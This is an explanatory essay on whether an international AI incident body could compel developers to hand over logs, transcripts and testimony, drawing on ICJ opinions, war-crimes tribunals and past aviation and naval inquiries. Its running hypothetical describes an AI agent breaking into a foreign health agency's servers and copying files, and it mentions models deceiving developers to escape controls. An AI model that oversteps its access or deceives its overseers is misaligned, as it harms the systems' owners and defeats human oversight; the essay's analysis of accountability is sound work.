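# Can an international AI incident body compel developers to produce records and testimony?

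## What an AI incident body would investigate, and what it means to compel

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Many incidents cross borders, because a company can train a model in one country and run it in a second, and the model can cause harm in a third. As of early December 2026, no international body was responsible for investigating how AI incidents happened, although governments, scientists and the UN Secretary-General had proposed one in some form that autumn. Any such body would eventually face a company that did not want to hand over its records. Whether the body could compel the company to do so would depend mostly on the legal text that created the body.

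An *incident body* is an international body whose tasks include finding out how an AI incident happened. Its *founding instrument* is the treaty, resolution or decision that creates it and sets its powers. The *developer* is the company or institution that trains or operates the AI system under investigation. Its *home state* is the state whose law governs the developer and whose courts can enforce orders against it.

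*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions of an AI incident in use and found that they split over whether to include harm that was "nearly caused". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases, counts near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, counts an event only once it has led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property, communities or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, falls between the two. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls.

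The definition of an incident matters because an investigator can normally use its powers only on the subjects its founding instrument covers. If the instrument covered only realised harm, a developer whose agent had broken into a hospital network but damaged nothing could refuse any demand for records by denying that an incident had occurred. Aviation solved this problem by including near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the international rules on air accidents require investigators to look into near misses, on the principle that the inquiry assigns no blame. The drawback of a wide definition is the number of cases, because developers' monitoring systems produce far more alerts than any international body could investigate.

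Gomez and colleagues proposed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Three kinds of event automatically get the highest priority, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system. They then applied the criteria on paper to ten documented incidents. They classified five as needing international coordination, two as deserving a lower-level alert, and three as needing neither, including a case of military targeting, a subject the criteria exclude. Because they tested their own scheme on cases they had picked, the exercise is better evidence of where the categories fail than of how often they would fail.

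### Three states and one agent

Suppose a developer with its headquarters and staff in State A runs an AI agent in a data centre that a cloud company operates in State B. The agent is a model that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. During one task, it gets into the servers of a public health agency in State C and copies files. The agency discovers the intrusion some weeks later. The developer admits that the agent was its own, denies that anyone told it to break in, and announces that it has fixed the fault. State C's government wants to know whether the developer's account is true, where the files went, and whether the same agent could do it again.

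The case is invented but plausible. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an agent from the American company OpenAI had reached nonpublic files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* An Australian government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. A government can use its own servers to establish what an agent accessed, without anyone's permission, but not why the agent went there.

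A poorer State C might not manage even the first half. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing AFP. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, raised nearly the same example in November. She asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and said it should, the Berliner Zeitung reported. Somebody would first have to find out what happened.

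### The evidence and who holds it

Six kinds of evidence would matter to an investigator in this case, and the developer holds most of them.

| Evidence | What it could settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs (commands run, tools used, sites visited, permissions) | How the agent got in and where it sent the files | The developer; the cloud company has machine and network logs, and the health agency has its own server logs |
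| Reasoning transcripts (the working text a model writes before it acts) | Whether the agent treated the break-in as part of its task | The developer, often alone, because customers commonly see a summary or nothing |
| Training and test records | Whether the developer had seen this behaviour before | The developer; outside evaluators have their own results |
| The model version involved | Whether the behaviour recurs when investigators repeat the task | The developer, though the weights may sit on the cloud company's machines |
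| Internal messages | What staff knew, and who approved the run | The developer, often on a software supplier's servers in some other state |
| Staff testimony | Decisions nobody wrote down, and gaps in the logs | Present and former employees, wherever they live |

Reasoning transcripts are weaker evidence than they look, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its output. An investigator would want to check them against the logs and against new runs of the same model. Those runs need the exact version, with the same instructions, tools and permissions. Developers frequently update and retire models, so an investigator who arrives a year after the incident may find that nobody can reconstruct the system that caused the harm.

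Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need the organisational record as much as the technical one. The organisational record covers design changes after release, the safeguards the developer documented, the risks it assumed, and how staff approved decisions or escalated problems. They also give three reasons why the technical record may be incomplete. Companies that deploy a model may not see everything that users put into it. The memory systems of current agents may not support tracing an incident back to its cause, particularly where several agents work together. Logging what users type also raises privacy problems, which gives developers a legitimate reason to keep less.

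The developer doesn't see everything either. A company can watch its model give dangerous help or leave its test environment without seeing the harm that follows, because that harm happens on other people's systems. Gomez and colleagues give this as one reason for wanting reports before anyone has confirmed harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In the three-state case, the agency in State C can see the damage, the developer in State A has most of the information that explains it, and the cloud company in State B has a partial record of the traffic between them. An incident body that could get documents from only one of the three would probably have to guess at the rest.

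### Request, report, subpoena

A body compels someone when it places a legal duty on that person to produce records or testify and attaches a consequence to refusal. A body that can do this has a *compulsory power*. A body that can only ask, with no legal penalty for the person who refuses, has a *power to request*. Many official texts impose a duty without a consequence, or place the duty on someone other than the person who has the documents, so they can sound stricter than they are.

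If the incident body writes to the developer and asks for the agent's logs from the week of the break-in, it is making a request. The developer may send everything, send a two-page summary, or refuse. Refusing may bring bad press or drive away customers, and companies do sometimes cooperate for that reason, but no court will act on a refusal.

A reporting duty is legally binding but gives an investigator fairly little. According to Sidhu and colleagues' summary, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to report. But the developer only has to send a notice to an office in one American state, and it classifies the event and writes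 the notice itself. If State A had California's law, the developer in the example might not have to report at all. Nobody was killed or injured, so the theft of the files would count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had also deceived the developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in the EU's AI Act, which in most cases also requires harm before the duty to report begins.

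A subpoena orders a named company or person to hand over specified documents, or to appear and answer questions under oath, by a certain date. The investigator chooses what to ask for. If a company ignores a subpoena from an American federal agency, the agency can generally ask a court to enforce it. Defying the court is contempt, which can mean mounting fines or, for an individual, jail. The developer can dispute the scope of the order, but it can't decide on its own that a model's reasoning transcripts are irrelevant.

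The usual difficulty for international bodies is who owes the duty, because treaties mostly bind states. If State A agrees by treaty to cooperate with the incident body, the duty falls on State A, and a refusal is a dispute between governments. The engineer who set up the agent's run has no duty to answer until a law that applies to her requires it.

A developer's home state can compel it more directly. Biometric Update reported that in June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, another large American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The directive concerned access to the models, not records or testimony, but it gives some idea of how fast a developer can act when its own government orders it to.

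### Where things stood in late 2026

None of the declarations, calls or channels of autumn 2026 gives anyone the power to compel a developer to do anything, and they lack different parts of that power.

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release, asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN member states to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Verification is the closest the Call comes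 to an investigator's power, but it does not specify who would verify what, or with whose consent. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the Call is not binding and creates no agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to a global agreement because it would take years to negotiate. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US could hold the companies to account now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks. He has a point about speed, but State C would mostly have to wait for State A to enforce those laws, and State A may have little wish to embarrass its own developer.

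The US-China channel followed on 25 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI, for "super intelligence", is President Trump's preferred name for AI). The agreement is between two governments and covers only communication. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an incident and who is at each end of the channel. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but reported nothing on how the channel would work.

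On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which they want made public eventually. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments by industry are not enough. Unlike an inquiry, a registry contains only what others submit, and the letter obliges nobody to submit anything because its signatories are private individuals.

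Nine heads of state or government, including those of Britain and France, signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The heads of nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed. The developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The declaration sets no consequence for breaking these commitments, and they do not extend to handing over records after an incident. On an international body, the signatories committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The most useful passage for an investigator may be the governments' undertaking to offer confidential channels to employees who raise concerns about systemic risks, which would help witnesses who want to talk.

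The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, at which Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year. He also asked for independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mediafax reported that the organisers had not set out to adopt a treaty. The Berliner Zeitung described the closing declaration as a political appeal and found no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

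UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico, reports that EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety on 1 December. On 3 December, US officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary set of safety commitments from September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on: an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. The companies hire those auditors, and State C could not expect them to answer its questions.

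The UN General Assembly will discuss responsible AI at an informal plenary on 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. But the United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their largest competitors, and Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. An incident body founded without the United States would have to reach those developers through the other countries where they do business. Emmanuel Macron seems to have had this approach in mind when he told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

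## How a founding instrument gives or withholds a power to compel

The governments and scientists who proposed an AI body in autumn 2026 mostly described its tasks and hardly mentioned what it could require of a developer. If states turned one of those proposals into a treaty without filling that gap, someone would have to interpret the treaty to decide whether the body could compel anyone. International lawyers have a fairly settled method for doing this, which comes mainly from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The ICJ gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. These opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts usually treat them as statements of the law.

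### From the text to what it implies

Unlike a state, which can do whatever international law does not forbid, an international organisation has only the powers that states confer on it. The ICJ (1996) called this the "principle of speciality", under which states create an organisation for particular purposes and those purposes limit what it may do.

To find out whether an organisation has a certain power, a lawyer starts with the words of its founding instrument. If a clause states the power, that is an express grant, and only its limits are open to argument. If no clause does, the lawyer reads the more general clauses for their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, as Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires. The lawyer then looks at how the parties have applied the text since they adopted it, which counts only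 if it shows that they agree on the reading. Finally, the lawyer asks whether the organisation needs the power to do the job that states gave it. A power found in this last way is called an implied power.

The order is not strict, because Article 31 treats text, purpose and practice as parts of one exercise, and judges move between them. But implication comes last, because it is needed only when the words are not enough.

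The 1996 opinion applied this method to an organisation that had gone beyond its founding instrument. In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the court whether a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given their effects on health and the environment. The WHO may ask the court only about matters within the scope of its own activities, so the judges had to decide whether the legality of using nuclear weapons was such a matter.

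The judges began with the WHO's constitution, which lists 22 functions. None of them mentions whether a hazardous activity is legal. The judges accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and help to protect populations from them, but they found that this work would be the same whether the weapons were legal or not. Earlier WHO resolutions had dealt only with health effects. The resolution that put the question of legality to the court had passed over opposition, so it could not prove on its own that the members agreed to a wider reading. The judges also could not imply a power to ask about legality, because the WHO did not need it for its tasks and the UN itself dealt with disarmament and the use of force. They declined to answer by eleven votes to three. On the same day, the court answered a very similar question from the UN General Assembly, whose remit includes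 peace and security.

The last of the WHO's 22 functions is to "take all necessary action" to attain its objective, but even this broad clause did not change the ICJ's decision. When supporters of the request argued that the assembly had passed its resolution by the proper majority, the ICJ replied that a vote can follow every procedural rule and still exceed the organisation's powers. So the members of an AI incident body could not give it subpoena power by passing a resolution, unless the founding instrument allowed them to extend its powers that way. States had much the same argument in 2018, when a majority in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to let its staff identify who was behind chemical attacks.

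### How far implication has gone

In the leading case on implied powers, the ICJ read a founding instrument much more broadly. In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its agents, both for its own losses and for the victim's. The UN Charter has no clause on the subject, and until then only states had brought such claims for injured individuals. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the victim's.

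In its 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, the International Court of Justice asked whether a power was "essential to the performance of" the UN's duties. The Court reasoned that the UN has to send agents to dangerous places, and that their own states may be unable or unwilling to bring claims on their behalf. Agents who rely on their own governments for protection may also lose their independence from them. The UN therefore had to be able to protect its agents itself.

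The ICJ also relied on promises that states had already made. The Charter obliges members to give the UN "every assistance", so the court could imply a power to bring a claim when a state broke an existing duty to the UN, without having to create a new duty.

Green Hackworth, the American judge, thought even this went too far. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, Hackworth (1949) accepted that the UN could claim for its own losses, because he could base that power on clauses about its legal capacity and privileges. He did not accept that it could claim for the victim. He held that implied powers "flow from a grant of expressed powers" and reach only what is necessary to use those powers. He saw no necessity here, since the victim's own state could still bring a claim. He also noted that the Charter clause on staff independence, which the majority relied on, appears in nearly the same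 words in the founding instruments of the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and several others. If the clause implied a right to claim for staff, all of these organizations had that right. He wrote that if the UN wanted the power, it could ask states to agree to it.

The majority started from an organisation's functions, and Hackworth from its stated powers. An incident body would do better under the majority's approach, because it could argue from what investigating requires. Under Hackworth's, it would have to show that a subpoena helps it use an express power, such as a power to hear witnesses. Later judges have followed the majority's wording, and the 1996 opinion quotes it. But the 1996 outcome was closer to Hackworth's caution, so a lawyer who cites only the 1949 formula gives a misleading idea of how easily judges imply powers.

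The most useful opinion for an ambitious incident body is probably the ICJ's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). Several members, including the Soviet Union and France, had refused to pay their share of the cost of the forces the UN sent to Egypt in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. The majority found that members did owe the money. It held that when the UN takes action that appears appropriate to one of its stated purposes, the action is presumed to be within its powers. It added that the UN has no procedure for striking down an organ's decisions, so each organ must, at least initially, judge its own jurisdiction. An incident body could adopt a rule of procedure that allowed subpoenas and argue that anyone who objected had to overcome the same presumption.

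In the same opinion, however, the ICJ said that the General Assembly can set up bodies to investigate, observe and supervise, but the way it uses them "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned". The court said only the Security Council could order coercive action. These remarks concerned bodies under the General Assembly, and states that join an AI treaty could consent in advance by ratifying it. They would still need to have consented to specific powers, so a lawyer would have to check the treaty's text.

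The presumption would also help less against a company than it did against governments. UN members who lost the argument about Egypt and the Congo already had a duty under the Charter to pay the expenses that the General Assembly apportioned to them. A developer could ignore a doubtful subpoena, and the body would then have to persuade a national court that a law made the order valid.

### Two criminal courts and their evidence

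None of those three opinions was about forcing anyone to give evidence, but the question arose directly at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Security Council created in 1993 to try war crimes. In January 1997, in the case against the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald issued a subpoena for documents to Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak. Croatia replied that it had to help with the tribunal's requests, but that the tribunal could not give such orders to a sovereign state.

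The trial judges sided with McDonald that July. According to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), they held that a subpoena power "may be implied if it is necessary" for the tribunal to fulfill its purposes and work effectively. According to the ICTY's summary, they also found that the Security Council intended the tribunal's orders to bind states. IWPR reported that on appeal the chief prosecutor, Louise Arbour, warned that the tribunal might get its facts wrong if states could withhold evidence on a whim.

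The appeal judges unanimously quashed both subpoenas in October. The ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997) separated the power to give orders from the power to punish disobedience. The tribunal could issue binding orders to states because Article 29 of its Statute required states to comply, and the Security Council had adopted the Statute under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it bind all UN members. But a subpoena carries a threat of penalty, and the tribunal, in the words of the judgement quoted by IWPR, "does not possess any power to take enforcement measures against sovereign States". The judges reasoned that the drafters would have written such a power into the Statute if they had wanted the tribunal to have it. When a state refused to comply, the tribunal could make a formal finding and report the state to the Security Council. It could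 not subpoena a minister for official documents instead, because a minister acting for the state stands in for it, and the state decides who answers.

The appeal judges held, however, that the tribunal could subpoena private individuals and hold them in contempt if they refused. The Statute does not mention subpoenas, but Article 19 allows a judge to issue the orders that a trial requires, and the tribunal's judges had listed subpoenas in the rules of procedure they wrote. The appeal judges also relied on the Statute's purpose and on what a criminal court has to be able to do. Unlike the orders to states, which rested almost wholly on the Statute's text, the subpoenas to individuals therefore rested largely on the tribunal's being a criminal court.

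Arbour's warning proved apt. Croatia opened its archives only after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999, too late for the trial. The trial judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in March 2000. In 2004, after seeing a large amount of new evidence, the appeal judges overturned most of the convictions and cut the sentence to nine years. The tribunal could issue a binding order throughout, but it could not make Croatia obey.

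The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), gave more support for a power to compel. The court was trying William Ruto, then Kenya's deputy president, and the broadcaster Joshua Sang over the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election, and eight prosecution witnesses had stopped cooperating. In April 2014 the trial judges, by a majority, summoned the witnesses and held that Kenya had to get them to testify, by compulsion if necessary, by video link or at a place in Kenya. The defence argued that the statute made testimony voluntary, because its list of the help states must give includes "facilitating the voluntary appearance" of witnesses.

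The majority relied partly on implied powers, reasoning that states could not have meant to set up a criminal court that could not obtain witnesses. They also relied on Article 64(6)(b), under which the trial judges may "require the attendance and testimony of witnesses", with the help of states if necessary. The ICC's appeal judges upheld the decision that October on the basis of the text. In their view, "require" created a legal obligation for the witness. They read the article on taking evidence as allowing the court to ask a member state to compel a witness to testify inside that state, and took the word "voluntary" to cover witnesses who travelled to The Hague.

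Even with that text, the ICC depended on Kenya to find the witnesses and bring them in, which Kenya could do because its own legislation gave effect to the Statute. Several of the eight then appeared and recanted their statements to investigators. The judges ended the case in April 2016 without a verdict.

Both courts also had a reason to compel that an incident body would not have. A defendant may go to prison, and human rights law entitles defendants to obtain the attendance of witnesses on their behalf. A criminal court that cannot summon anyone may be unable to hold a fair trial, so judges have strong grounds to assume that its founders wanted it to have the power. An incident body that reports on why an AI agent broke into a hospital sends nobody to prison. Its report may be more important to the public than most trials, which is a good reason for states to give it a subpoena power but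 a weaker reason to assume that they already have.

### States outside the treaty, companies inside it

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, and under Article 35 such a state takes on a duty only by accepting it expressly in writing. The Rome Statute follows the same principle. The ICC can request help from Kenya, which ratified the Statute, but may only "invite" help from a state that has not. Croatia had to obey the Yugoslavia tribunal's orders, although no state ratified the tribunal's Statute, because the Security Council created the tribunal and every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

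In the example of the agent that broke into State C's health agency, suppose that States B and C join the incident body's treaty but A, the developer's home state, does not. B may owe the body some help with the cloud company's logs, but A, where most of the evidence is, owes it nothing. Given what President Trump has said about global AI regulation, the United States may well end up in A's position.

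The 1949 opinion does not establish that states must obey an organisation they have not joined. The ICJ found that the UN could bring claims even against non-member states. Fifty states, the judges wrote, "representing the vast majority" of the international community, had the power to create an organisation that outsiders had to recognise as a legal person. But having to recognise that a body exists and can bring a claim does not mean having to obey it, and the judges assumed that the outside state had already broken some other international obligation. The frontier AI call that Finland and Norway launched in September also had only 22 signatories, compared with the fifty states that created the UN.

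Companies in a member state are not parties either, so the treaty's duties normally fall on their government. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that railway workers in Danzig could rely directly on an agreement between Danzig and Poland. It reasoned that a treaty does not automatically create rights and duties for individuals, but that the parties can intend it to, as Danzig and Poland had. So states can write a treaty that puts duties on companies, but a court would need to find that they meant to, and would look for language addressed to companies, or at least about them.

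### "The body shall investigate serious AI incidents"

Suppose that State A does ratify, and that this sentence is all the treaty contains about the body's powers. The body asks the developer for its agent's reasoning transcripts and the developer refuses. A lawyer for the body could argue as follows:

1. The treaty obliges the body to investigate.
2. It cannot investigate a serious incident properly without records and testimony that only the developer has.
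3. Some developers will refuse a request.
4. An international body has the powers that are essential to its duties.
5. The body can therefore order the developer to produce the evidence, with a penalty for refusal.

The word "shall" requires the body to investigate, so it can't drop a case because a government finds it awkward. But the sentence binds only the body and doesn't require a developer to answer even a letter from it.

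The strongest point in the argument is that the developer holds most of the evidence that would explain the break-in. A body that reported "cause unknown" whenever a company kept quiet would be close to useless. The argument is weaker on the word "investigate", because an investigator who collects the victim's logs and the cloud company's records, interviews former employees and reports that the developer refused to take part has still carried out an investigation, even if a poor one. The body's lawyer would have a better case if the clause read "shall determine the cause of serious AI incidents", because some causes can't be determined from outside the company.

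Refusals are likely too, probably most of all in the worst cases, when the developer faces lawsuits. But a power is essential only if a lesser one would not be enough, so refusals don't prove that the body itself needs subpoena power. It could ask State A to obtain the records under State A's own law, which would intrude less on the company and on the state. If State A has no suitable law, or doesn't want to use it, the body cannot get the records this way, but the treaty State A agreed to did not oblige it to do more.

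The body's lawyer would take the legal premise from the 1949 opinion, which is good law but only gave the UN a way to enforce duties that states already owed it. The incident body would be using an implied power to place a new duty on a company that never agreed to anything, and to punish a breach of it. In Blaškić's case, the appeal judges refused to imply a power to penalise states, even for a criminal tribunal backed by the Security Council. They did imply one over private individuals, and the body's lawyer would certainly cite that. But that tribunal was trying people for war crimes, and its Statute already obliged every state to carry out its orders. The incident body does not try war crimes, and states have no such obligation to carry out its orders.

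Even if all four premises are accepted, they do not establish the conclusion. A penalty needs a court to impose it, a procedure for contesting it, and rules on trade secrets and self-incrimination. A seven-word clause contains none of these, so judges would have to invent them. They would also ask why the drafters left them out when the Rome Statute and many national laws could have served as models. Perhaps the negotiators couldn't agree and hoped that practice would fill the gap, but that would show they had not agreed to a subpoena.

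Later practice is also unlikely to create a power to compel. Developers might answer the body's requests for ten years, but voluntary cooperation is not evidence that they are obliged to answer. The practice would have to show that the states that joined the treaty agree on what it means, and a single objection from a large developer's home state would make that agreement hard to establish.

The better view is that the clause contains no power to subpoena a developer. This is close to certain for companies, since a national court asked to fine a developer would want a law authorising the fine, and the clause isn't one. State A's own obligations are less clear. The clause surely implies that the body can use the ordinary means of doing its job, such as writing to anyone it likes, interviewing people who are willing to talk, hiring experts and publishing its findings, including the names of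 those who refused. In a 1980 opinion about a WHO office in Egypt, the ICJ also held that an organisation and its host state must cooperate in good faith, and a court might well expect something similar of a state that had joined an incident body. On that reading, State A would probably break its obligations if it forbade the developer to answer, but it would not break them by declining to compel an answer.

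## Fact-finding bodies that could only ask

Several international investigations could do little more than ask for evidence. The more successful ones usually got their best evidence from someone other than the party under suspicion, or from that party's successors years later.

### Five admirals and a fishing fleet

At peace conferences in The Hague in 1899 and 1907, governments agreed on a procedure for disputes about facts. Two states that disagreed about an event could appoint a commission of inquiry and agree in writing on the facts it would examine and its powers. The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (Centre for International Law) adds rules on evidence that apply unless the two states choose others.

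Article 22 entitles the commission to ask either party for information. In Article 23 the parties undertake to supply it, "as fully as they may think possible", with whatever it needs to understand the facts. Each government therefore judges how much is possible, and can withhold a document and still claim to have kept its promise. The rule on witnesses is stricter. The parties undertake to use the means available under their own law to make witnesses in their territory appear, though a government whose law gives it no way to compel witnesses has promised very little. If a witness can't travel, the parties undertake to have their own officials take the evidence. The commission has to summon every witness through the government of the place where the witness is.

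Under Article 24, states outside the dispute must carry out the commission's requests so far as their law allows, and may refuse only if they consider that a request would impair their sovereign rights or safety. That exception is wide, but a state has to invoke it, whereas a party to the dispute can simply send less. None of these articles sets a penalty. In the case of the agent that broke into State C's health agency, a Hague commission could ask State A for the agent's reasoning transcripts, and State A could answer that it had supplied what it thought possible.

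The most famous of these commissions worked under the 1899 rules, which had the clause on supplying information but nothing on witnesses. On the night of 21 October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, killing two fishermen, wounding six and sinking a boat. France suggested an inquiry, and five weeks after the attack the two governments signed the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904). They asked five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, to establish what had happened, who was responsible and how much those responsible were to blame. Each government promised to help "to the utmost extent" that it found possible.

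Neither government openly refused to help, but each gave the commission a version of events that suited it. The United Press Association's *North Sea Commission* reported from Paris in January 1905 that both sides were keeping to their stories, and that the Russians claimed to have fired on two torpedo boats. The fleet left some officers at the Spanish port of Vigo, according to the catalogue of Royal Museums Greenwich, but its commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, sailed on towards the Pacific. The commissioners had his written report but never questioned him.

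The commissioners worked largely from evidence that Russia did not control. The trawlermen's accounts agreed with one another. The captain of a passing English steamer had described the Russian ships in enough detail for the commissioners to identify them. Another Russian admiral had lit up the same trawlers with a searchlight shortly before, seen that they were harmless and moved on. The cruiser *Aurora* had shell holes that suggested the Russian ships had been firing at one another. The commissioners' report, which the American ambassador in London forwarded to Washington in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905), records the majority's view that no torpedo boats were nearby and that the firing was not justifiable. The Russian commissioner disagreed. The majority also wrote that they lacked the details to determine what the ships had fired at, or why they kept firing to port.

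Russia accepted the report and paid about $300,000, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. The inquiry succeeded mainly because both governments wanted a way out of a crisis that could have led to war. The commissioners made acceptance easier by adding that their findings did not discredit the admiral's military abilities or his humanity. A developer facing lawsuits, or a government protecting its leading AI company, may not want the facts settled nearly as much.

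### Two airliners

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, can begin an inquiry without a suspect's agreement. Article 55(e) of its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, allows its Council to investigate, at any member state's request, a situation that seems to create avoidable obstacles to international air navigation. The article doesn't oblige anyone to give the Council evidence. ICAO's investigators also lack the legal powers that many national air accident investigators have over wreckage, records and witnesses.

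On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which was flying from New York to Seoul and had strayed hundreds of kilometres off its route and over Soviet territory. All 269 people on board died. Two weeks later the ICAO Council ordered an investigation and urged every party to cooperate. The Soviet Union sent an account saying the airliner was spying, but no radar records or recordings from its air defences. It also concealed that its divers had found both flight recorders that autumn. A memo that Moscow released in 1992 shows that the defence minister and the head of the KGB had advised the Soviet leader not to give the recorders to ICAO or admit having them.

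Without the recorders, the investigators ran simulations with help from Boeing and the maker of the aircraft's navigation system to work out which mistakes could have produced the route. Their December 1983 report offered more than one possible explanation. They found no sign that the crew had known they were off course, but they could not prove what had gone wrong in the cockpit, and suspicions of espionage persisted for years.

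Russia gave ICAO the original tapes only in January 1993, nearly ten years after the aircraft was lost and after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It also handed over recordings of its air-defence communications, and the Council had the investigation completed. The tapes showed that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading, which confirmed one of the explanations from 1983. Even then, the investigators could not tell whether the crew had never switched the autopilot to the navigation system or had switched it too late for it to work.

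The second case took about fourteen months. On 23 May 2021 controllers in Minsk told the crew of Ryanair flight 4978, from Athens to Vilnius, that there was a bomb on board. The aircraft landed in Minsk, where Belarusian authorities arrested a dissident journalist, Roman Protasevich, and his partner, Sofia Sapega. Four days later the Council, citing Article 55(e), decided by a majority to open a fact-finding investigation, and "called upon" member states to collaborate with it.

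Belarus cooperated up to a point. It submitted documents and let the investigators interview people in Minsk for four days that August. It explained the diversion by pointing to an emailed bomb threat, which it claimed had reached the airport at 09:25 UTC, about five minutes before the controller warned the crew. According to the final version of ICAO's *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022), the investigators tried to check this by asking for the mail server's logs and the original message files, but Belarus replied that it had erased them under its data retention policy. The investigators did not get the staff's mobile phone records either. Belarus also failed to supply the full airport camera footage, citing the time that had passed, although it had given the team a documentary-style film containing extracts from the same recordings. The investigators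 wrote that they had no satisfactory explanation for the loss, since Belarus's own criminal case was still open.

The team also wanted to interview the controller who had handled the flight. Belarusian officials said he had not come back from his summer leave and they could not contact him. He had fled the country with his family in July 2021, according to Meduza's *UN aviation agency releases fact-finding report on Ryanair incident in Belarus* (2022).

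Evidence against the official story came from abroad. The threat had come from an account with a Swiss email company. Lithuania, which was running its own criminal investigation, obtained the account's records from the Swiss authorities through mutual legal assistance (the system states use to collect evidence for one another's criminal cases) and passed them to ICAO. The records showed only one message to Minsk, at 09:56, about 26 minutes after the controller had warned the crew. But ICAO could not settle the matter in the first version of its report, which it gave to member states in January 2022, because it lacked the server logs. The Council extended the investigation to find what The Journal (2022) described as "missing facts".

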